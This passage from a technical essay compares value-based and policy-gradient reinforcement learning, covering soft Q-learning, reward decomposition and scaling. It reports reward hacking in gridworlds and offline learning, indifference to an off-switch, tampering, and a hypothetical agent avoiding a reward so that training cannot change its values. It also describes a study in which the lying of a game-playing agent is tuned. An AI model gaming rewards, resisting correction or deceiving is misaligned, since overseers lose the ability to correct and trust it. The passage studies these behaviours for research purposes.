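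Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. Conservative Q-learning, another pessimistic method, scored 81.4 with the true reward on a walking task and only 2.0 with zero reward. But once the falls had been removed, it scored just 2.1 even with the true reward, so the false reward can't be the whole cause of the failure.

A commenter on Turner's 2024 post cites the robustness of offline learning as a reason to worry less about reinforcement learning itself. He blames most reward hacking on the instability of online learning, where the agent collects its own data, and thinks safety researchers should have concentrated on that. His example is CoastRunners, the video game that the boat-race gridworld is based on.

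The hopping results support part of this claim, but the protection comes from gaps in the data. If a dataset for the tomato environment included many episodes under the bucket, with the maximum reward recorded, pessimism would not steer the learner away from the bucket. Li and colleagues warn that unfavourable data can produce the wrong behaviour even when the reward is right.

These agents aren't straightforward examples of greedy choice either. Their actions are continuous, so algorithms such as ATAC train a separate policy using the value estimates. These pessimistic estimates are meant to be lower than the true return, whereas a DQN's Q-values have no penalty for pessimism and tend to be too high.

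### The raspberry and the blueberry

An online agent also learns only from the data it has, but its own choices produce those data. Turner made this point in the comments on his 2022 essay, replying to Christiano's view that training tends to favour whatever gets more reward. A DQN's loss depends on the transitions in its replay buffer, so it can't learn from an experience it has never had. Those transitions depend on its past actions, and therefore on its past updates.

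Turner imagines an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries. It now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent explores only by following its current policy, it may never enter the maze, and the larger reward will never affect its training. A more sophisticated agent might stay away on purpose. It could predict that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries, and that it would then get fewer raspberries.

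One critic replied that this combination of abilities is bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward. He argued that a sensible planning agent would therefore go for the blueberry, and bet that EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, would do so in such a maze. Another commenter defended Turner by asking, as in the AlphaZero dispute, whether planning corrects a learned value function that doesn't match the reward. The critic thought it would, and added that a mismatch could be possible without being common.

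The critic is right about an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward, but Turner's agent ranks them by raspberries. The ability to predict a reward doesn't by itself make an agent want it. Turner does expect his agent to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value. The example doesn't settle which kind of planner training would produce.

A DQN can't avoid the blueberry on purpose, because it doesn't predict its own updates and its programmers set its exploration rate. But it can easily miss the blueberry. If it has four moves and acts at random 10% of the time, it makes any particular non-greedy move with probability 0.025. If the blueberry is three such moves away, the agent will make them in a row about once in 64,000 attempts. If it is ten moves away, the odds are about one in 10¹⁶.

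### Greedy choice, exploration and data

Exploration explains why Rainbow found the loopholes that Turner's agent would miss. In most of the gridworlds, its exploration rate started at 100% and fell to 1% over 900,000 steps, so it had many chances to find the bucket by accident in such small grids. A2C found the same loopholes without comparing Q-values, so exploiting them didn't require greedy choice. Both algorithms reinforce whatever the agent finds that brings reward, including a bucket.

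The whisky result comes from the greedy rule in the TD target, not the one that selects actions. Replacing the target's maximum with the value of the next action taken, and changing nothing else in Rainbow, was enough to change the behaviour. The same maximum contributed to Rainbow's indifference to the off-switch, as did the choice of which action to record. Greedy action selection was clearly the obstacle only in the room with the hostile opponent.

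In the tampering example with approval scores, greedy choice does harm through the data, by determining which Q-values the agent updates often. Correcting the step size fixes the problem without changing how the agent selects actions. The offline results depend instead on data and pessimism. With the same algorithm and the same reversed reward, the hopping robot scored 91.5 on one dataset and 48.1 on another.

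## How far policy-gradient agents differ

An agent can take the argmax of a policy's preferences as well as of Q-values, so the two families differ in what these numbers represent after training. Q-values estimate return, whereas REINFORCE's preferences are not estimates of any quantity. A common change to the training objective reduces this difference.

### Preferences that settle at Q-values

In the corridor, REINFORCE would push the two preferences apart forever. Designers often prevent this with entropy regularization, which charges the agent for departing from a reference policy $\bar\pi$, such as one that takes every action equally often. For a single decision with average rewards $\bar r(a)$, the agent then maximizes

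$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\bar r(a)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy is from the reference, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the price. The best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\bar\pi(a)\,e^{\bar r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b)\,e^{\bar r(b)/\tau}}$$

With a uniform reference policy, the best policy is a softmax of the rewards divided by the temperature. If going right gives a reward of 1 and going left gives 0.8, the best policy goes right 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. As the temperature falls to zero, the policy becomes greedy, and *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) identifies ordinary Q-learning with this limit. In longer tasks, Q-values replace the rewards, and the returns include the penalties for later steps.

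A policy-gradient agent that reaches this optimum has preferences equal to the Q-values divided by $\tau$, plus a constant. In the example with a temperature of 0.1, the preferences differ by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and more training doesn't push them further apart. The difference between two preferences can now be wrong, since a difference of 3 would overstate how much better the action "right" is. Because the constant is still arbitrary, an observer who knows the temperature can work out the gap between the two returns but not the returns themselves.

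### The soft Q-learning equivalence

Soft Q-learning is the value-based method for the same objective. Its agent learns Q-values and samples actions from their softmax. The highest Q-value gives way to a smoothed maximum, $V = \tau \ln \sum_b \bar\pi(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\tau}$, and rearranging the softmax formula gives

$$Q(a) = V + \tau \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

In the example with a temperature of 0.1, $V$ is 0.943, and the second term is 0.057 for right and −0.143 for left.

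Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, substitute this expression into the gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12(Q(a)-r)^2$. If the agent samples its actions from $\pi$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V + \tau\ln\tfrac{\pi(a)}{\bar\pi(a)} - r\big)\big(\nabla V + \tau\nabla\ln\pi(a)\big)\Big]$$

Consider the terms that contain $\nabla\ln\pi(a)$. The average of $\nabla\ln\pi(a)$ is zero, because raising one action's probability lowers the others', so $V$ drops out. The remainder is the policy gradient of the regularized objective, multiplied by $-\tau$. In the terms with $\nabla V$, the average of $\tau\ln(\pi/\bar\pi)$ is exactly the KL charge, so these terms move $V$ towards the average reward minus the charge, written $\hat v$:

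$$\nabla L = -\tau\,\nabla\big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)\big) + (V - \hat v)\,\nabla V$$

Soft Q-learning therefore makes a policy-gradient update and a value-fitting update at once. Suppose the temperature is 1, both Q-values start at 0, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for left. The agent takes each action half the time, so with a step size of 1, soft Q-learning raises the Q-value for right by 0.5 on average and does not change the Q-value for left. The policy-gradient part of this update is +0.25 for right and −0.25 for left, and the value-fitting part is +0.25 for both. Schulman and colleagues extend the calculation to tasks with many steps, using targets that add up several observed rewards.

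The paper offers this result as a partial explanation of why Q-learning works even though its Q-values are often very inaccurate. If its updates are equivalent to policy-gradient updates, the agent can improve its choices without predicting returns well.

### Where practice departs from the equivalence

The derivation requires the agent to sample its actions from the softmax of its current Q-values. A DQN instead acts $\epsilon$-greedily and learns from a replay buffer full of transitions from older policies. It also uses a hard maximum and has no penalty for departing from a reference policy. Even when all the conditions hold, the two gradients match only on average, so they may differ on a small batch.

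Soft Q-learning weights value fitting by $1/\tau$ relative to the policy gradient. At the usual temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, that weight is 100, whereas the actor-critic method A2C normally uses about 0.5. Schulman and colleagues found that a weight of 100 made learning unstable in both methods, so they rescaled the two terms to match A2C's usual setting.

After this change, Q-learning and A2C had almost identical learning curves on most of the Atari games tested, with three runs each. The Q-learning version needed neither a target network nor an exploration schedule. But it used A2C's network and way of collecting data, so the experiment shows that one can build a Q-learner that behaves like a policy-gradient agent, but not that a standard DQN behaves like one.

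The researchers also changed one line of a standard DQN, replacing the maximum in the target with a smoothed maximum. One version seemed slightly better than the original and another was worse, although the two versions' targets differed only by a constant at every step. A positive constant rewards the agent for making episodes last longer, which may explain the slight improvement.

### Value for learning and value for acting

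Neuroscientists have a related dispute. Many model animals' choices with reinforcement learning, but critics doubt that brains store a numerical value for each action. Some of these critics recommend policy-gradient models because they seem to need no such values.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient agents need values to learn, though not to act. REINFORCE scales each update by the return, which is a one-sample estimate of the action's Q-value under the current policy. Scaling by the immediate reward instead wouldn't work. In the corridor, it would reinforce only the last step to the coin, and the agent would learn nothing in cells 1 and 2. Fox and Loewenstein think researchers may overlook this because many animal experiments consist of single decisions, where the expected reward and the expected return are the same.

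REINFORCE's value estimates have been called "volatile" because the agent doesn't keep them from one episode to the next. A value-based agent instead has a volatile policy, derived from its Q-values each time it acts. On this view, both families alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, and differ in whether they store the values or the policy. The choice also affects memory, since Q-learning can update after every transition, while REINFORCE has to store the whole episode. Some policy-gradient variants avoid even the volatile estimate by keeping a running trace of past states and actions.

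Fox and Loewenstein trace the need for value to the objective, which both families share, and they count the learning algorithm as part of the agent. That makes sense for an animal, which keeps learning. What the agent has stored matters more for a frozen network, and a frozen REINFORCE agent has no value estimates left. An observed return is also a very limited kind of value, because the agent uses it once and can't look up the return of an action it didn't take.

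### Large action spaces

Practitioners usually prefer policy gradients when there are too many actions to compare, as with a robot whose joints can each turn by any angle. Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in Complex Action Spaces Without Policy Gradients*, argue that the advantage comes from three techniques that value-based methods can adopt:

- Policy-gradient methods learn from a sample of actions instead of summing over all of them.
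- The policy retains what earlier updates found out about good actions, so the agent doesn't have to search from scratch in every state.
- When these methods learn Q-values, the network usually takes the action as an input, so it can apply what it learns about one action to similar ones. A DQN has a separate output for each action.

A Q-learning method called QMLE uses these techniques. It draws some candidate actions at random and others from networks that predict which action will be best. It computes a Q-value for each candidate, chooses the one with the highest value, and trains the networks to propose that action more often.

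One test compared QMLE with the deterministic policy gradient, which adjusts its action by following the slope of a learned Q-function. The agent made a single decision with two continuous dimensions, and the reward had two peaks of different heights. The deterministic policy gradient always settled on the lower peak, even though its Q-function was accurate enough to show the higher one. QMLE found the higher peak if some of its candidate actions came from the whole action space, but it also got stuck if all of them came from close to the current best action. Q-learning alone was therefore not enough to find the higher peak in this test, and QMLE also needed wide sampling.

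QMLE was tested on 18 simulated control tasks with up to 38 action dimensions. It matched or beat DDPG, its closest policy-gradient counterpart, on 14 of the 16 tasks that had DDPG scores. It fell behind DMPO, a stronger method, when actions had many dimensions. The scores for the other methods came from earlier publications, so these comparisons are less controlled than the two-peak test.

QMLE's greedy action is only the best of the candidates it sampled, and its predictors are effectively policies. The need to handle many actions therefore doesn't cleanly separate value-based agents from policy-gradient agents.

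### Changing what an agent maximizes

A better test is whether someone can change what a trained agent maximizes without training it again. Reward decomposition makes this possible for some value-based agents. The designers split the reward into components $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and the network learns a separate Q-value for each component. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

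$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_k m_k\,Q_k(s,a)$$

Suppose that a gem worth 0.5 lies just beyond cell 1 in the corridor, while the coin worth 1 is still beyond cell 3. Taking either ends the episode. With both weights at 1, the trained agent always moves right, and its Q-values have these components:

| Cell | Left, coin | Left, gem | Right, coin | Right, gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 |
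| 2 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter raises the gem's weight to 3, making it worth 1.5. In cell 1, the agent immediately switches to moving left, because 1.5 is more than 0.81. But in cell 2 it still moves right, although going for the gem would return 1.35 instead of 0.9. The new weight changes how the agent values its forecasts, but its Q-values for moving left from cell 2 are still based on the old policy, in which it turns round in cell 1 and heads for the coin.

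Successor features apply the same idea to any measurable features of the environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi$, then a policy's Q-values are

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

where $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the features. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the weights as preferences for the features. Once the agent has learned $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$, anyone can work out what the policy is worth under new weights by multiplication.

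*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines this with generalized policy improvement, which uses several policies at once. The agent stores successor features for each policy, computes each policy's Q-values under the new weights, and takes the action with the highest Q-value across all the policies. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that if the Q-values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy.

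In the corridor, adding a second stored policy that always moves left fixes the problem. Under that policy, moving left from cell 2 has a gem component of 0.45, which becomes 1.35 with the new weight. The agent now moves left in every cell. With deep networks, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports good policies on unseen tasks "almost instantaneously". It also derives performance guarantees for rewards that aren't exact weighted sums of the features. But changing the weights can't make the agent seek gems if none of the features register them.

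### Lying in the game of Coup

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) used reward decomposition to change how often an agent lied in the card game Coup. Each player has hidden cards that permit certain actions, but players may claim cards they don't hold. Another player can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. The last player with cards wins. The program can easily identify lies by comparing each claim with the player's hand.

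The researchers trained DQN-type agents with a recurrent network that had four outputs per action. One predicted the reward for winning, which was 10. The others predicted rewards of 1 each for successful lies, successful challenges and tricking an opponent into a wrong challenge. In the main experiment, only the reward for winning had a weight above zero during training. The network still learned to predict the other three rewards, but those predictions didn't affect the agent's choices.

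After training, the researchers varied the weight on lying between −5 and 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, as many as 70% of the agent's actions were lies. Returning the weight to 0 reduced lying substantially, but this only restored the agent's training objective. Negative weights are a better test of whether the method can suppress behaviour learned in training. They reduced lying to almost zero, and the agent won nearly as often as before.

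Positive weights made the agent win less often. Keane and colleagues suggest that lying is useful in only a few situations in Coup. A penalty changes the agent's choice in those situations, while a bonus leads it to lie in many others where lying is risky. The same pattern appeared when they matched each version of the agent with the opponents that were hardest for it to beat.

The method worked here under favourable conditions. Someone had to decide before training that lying should be a component, and the program had to detect every lie. The lying component counted only successful lies, so a lie that opponents would probably catch received a smaller penalty. The researchers prove that the weighted sum of the Q-values converges in a tabular version, but their proof does not cover components with a weight of zero, such as lying in the main experiment.

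### What an ordinary DQN lacks

An ordinary DQN has one output per action, which combines the value from all reward components. A Q-value of 6 might consist of 5 from winning and 1 from lying, or come entirely from winning. The designers can't subtract the part due to lying, and a DQN trained only on winning has never estimated that part. To change what the DQN maximizes, they have to train it again, as they would with an ordinary policy-gradient agent.

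Experimenters could discourage immediate lies in either kind of agent by lowering the outputs for actions that are lies. This wouldn't account for lies that an honest action might lead to later, whereas a decomposed Q-value includes them. It would also be hard to choose how much to lower a policy's outputs, because without entropy regularization the policy's preferences have no fixed relation to reward.

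Keane and colleagues say it isn't clear how to extend their method to policy-based algorithms. An actor-critic agent could have a decomposed critic, but the critic doesn't choose the actions, so changing the weights on its components wouldn't affect the agent's behavior until the actor had trained further. Designers could instead train a policy on many weightings, with the weights as an input. Retargeting is easier with Q-values because they add up in units of reward, but only if the designers have kept the components separate.

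### Training language models

Policy gradients currently dominate the training of language models. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that developers usually use them to train models on human preferences. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) names PPO and GRPO as the main methods for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

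*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this preference to vocabulary size, arguing that finding the highest Q-value among 32,000 to 128,000 tokens at every position is intractable. This explanation is weak because a language model already computes a score for every token before choosing one. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* conjectures, more plausibly, that developers expect repeated bootstrapping to be unstable in such large models. A pretrained language model is also already a policy, because it outputs token probabilities.

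These methods can still use learned values. In PPO, a critic predicts the return from the text so far, and *Start Classifying* (2026) notes that developers typically train it on bootstrapped targets. As Fox and Loewenstein would expect, these values guide learning but aren't used to choose tokens.

Some researchers train language models by value-based methods. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), one approach uses the relation between policies and Q-values under regularization. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, so a token's advantage is the change in its log-probability multiplied by the temperature. If training raises a token's probability from 10% to 30% at a temperature of 0.1, the implied advantage is 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11. This holds only at the optimum of the regularized objective, so one can't infer returns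 directly from a partly trained model.

Q-SFT, a method in the survey, trains token probabilities to encode Q-values directly. Other methods leave the language model unchanged and train a separate value network. The survey lists better sample efficiency, greater stability and convergence guarantees among the reported advantages of value-based training. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* returns to minimizing the Bellman error directly, which produced poor predictions in the robot experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues. It argues that this is worth trying again for text generation, which is deterministic because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token.

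*Represented but Not Used* tests a controller meant to make language model agents act on values that they represent but don't use. The controller reads an estimate of value from the model's activations, then edits those activations using a transformation learned from natural differences between good and bad actions. This improved the agent's results.

### How Q-learning scales

Value-based methods can reuse old data, which makes them attractive for robots and industrial control, where there are logs of past behaviour to learn from. But more data hasn't been enough for long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions from each of four hard simulated robot tasks. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve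 the problem.

To find out why, the researchers used a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A DQN with one-step targets had about the same TD error as one that summed 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping. But the one-step DQN's Q-values were much less accurate, with errors that grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer.

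Xu, Srivastava and colleagues explain how this happens in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026). In a chain of states with no discount and a known final value, the error in the first Q-value is the sum of the Bellman errors along the chain. If these are independent and typically about 0.1, the first Q-value will typically be off by 0.1 × √256 = 1.6 in a chain of 256 steps, and by 6.4 in one of 4,096. If they all have the same sign, the error in the longer chain will be about 410. Discounting limits how much the error grows with the length of the chain.

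Park and colleagues found that longer targets helped on several of the four robot tasks, but no method mastered all of them. Value learning wasn't the only obstacle. One of the four standard methods imitated the data without learning values, and it improved on some tasks when the researchers split its policy into a part that chose subgoals and a part that pursued them. These experiments don't compare Q-learning with online policy gradients, so they can't show that policy gradients would have scaled better.

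Longer targets also have a drawback, because they include the rewards that followed any poor actions in the data. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target past a recorded action only if that action's Q-value is at least as high as the highest among several alternatives. Their method outperformed both one-step and fixed multi-step targets on long robot tasks, although most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps. The rule depends on how the network's Q-values rank the actions, so if they rank a poor recorded action too high, the target will include the rewards that followed it.
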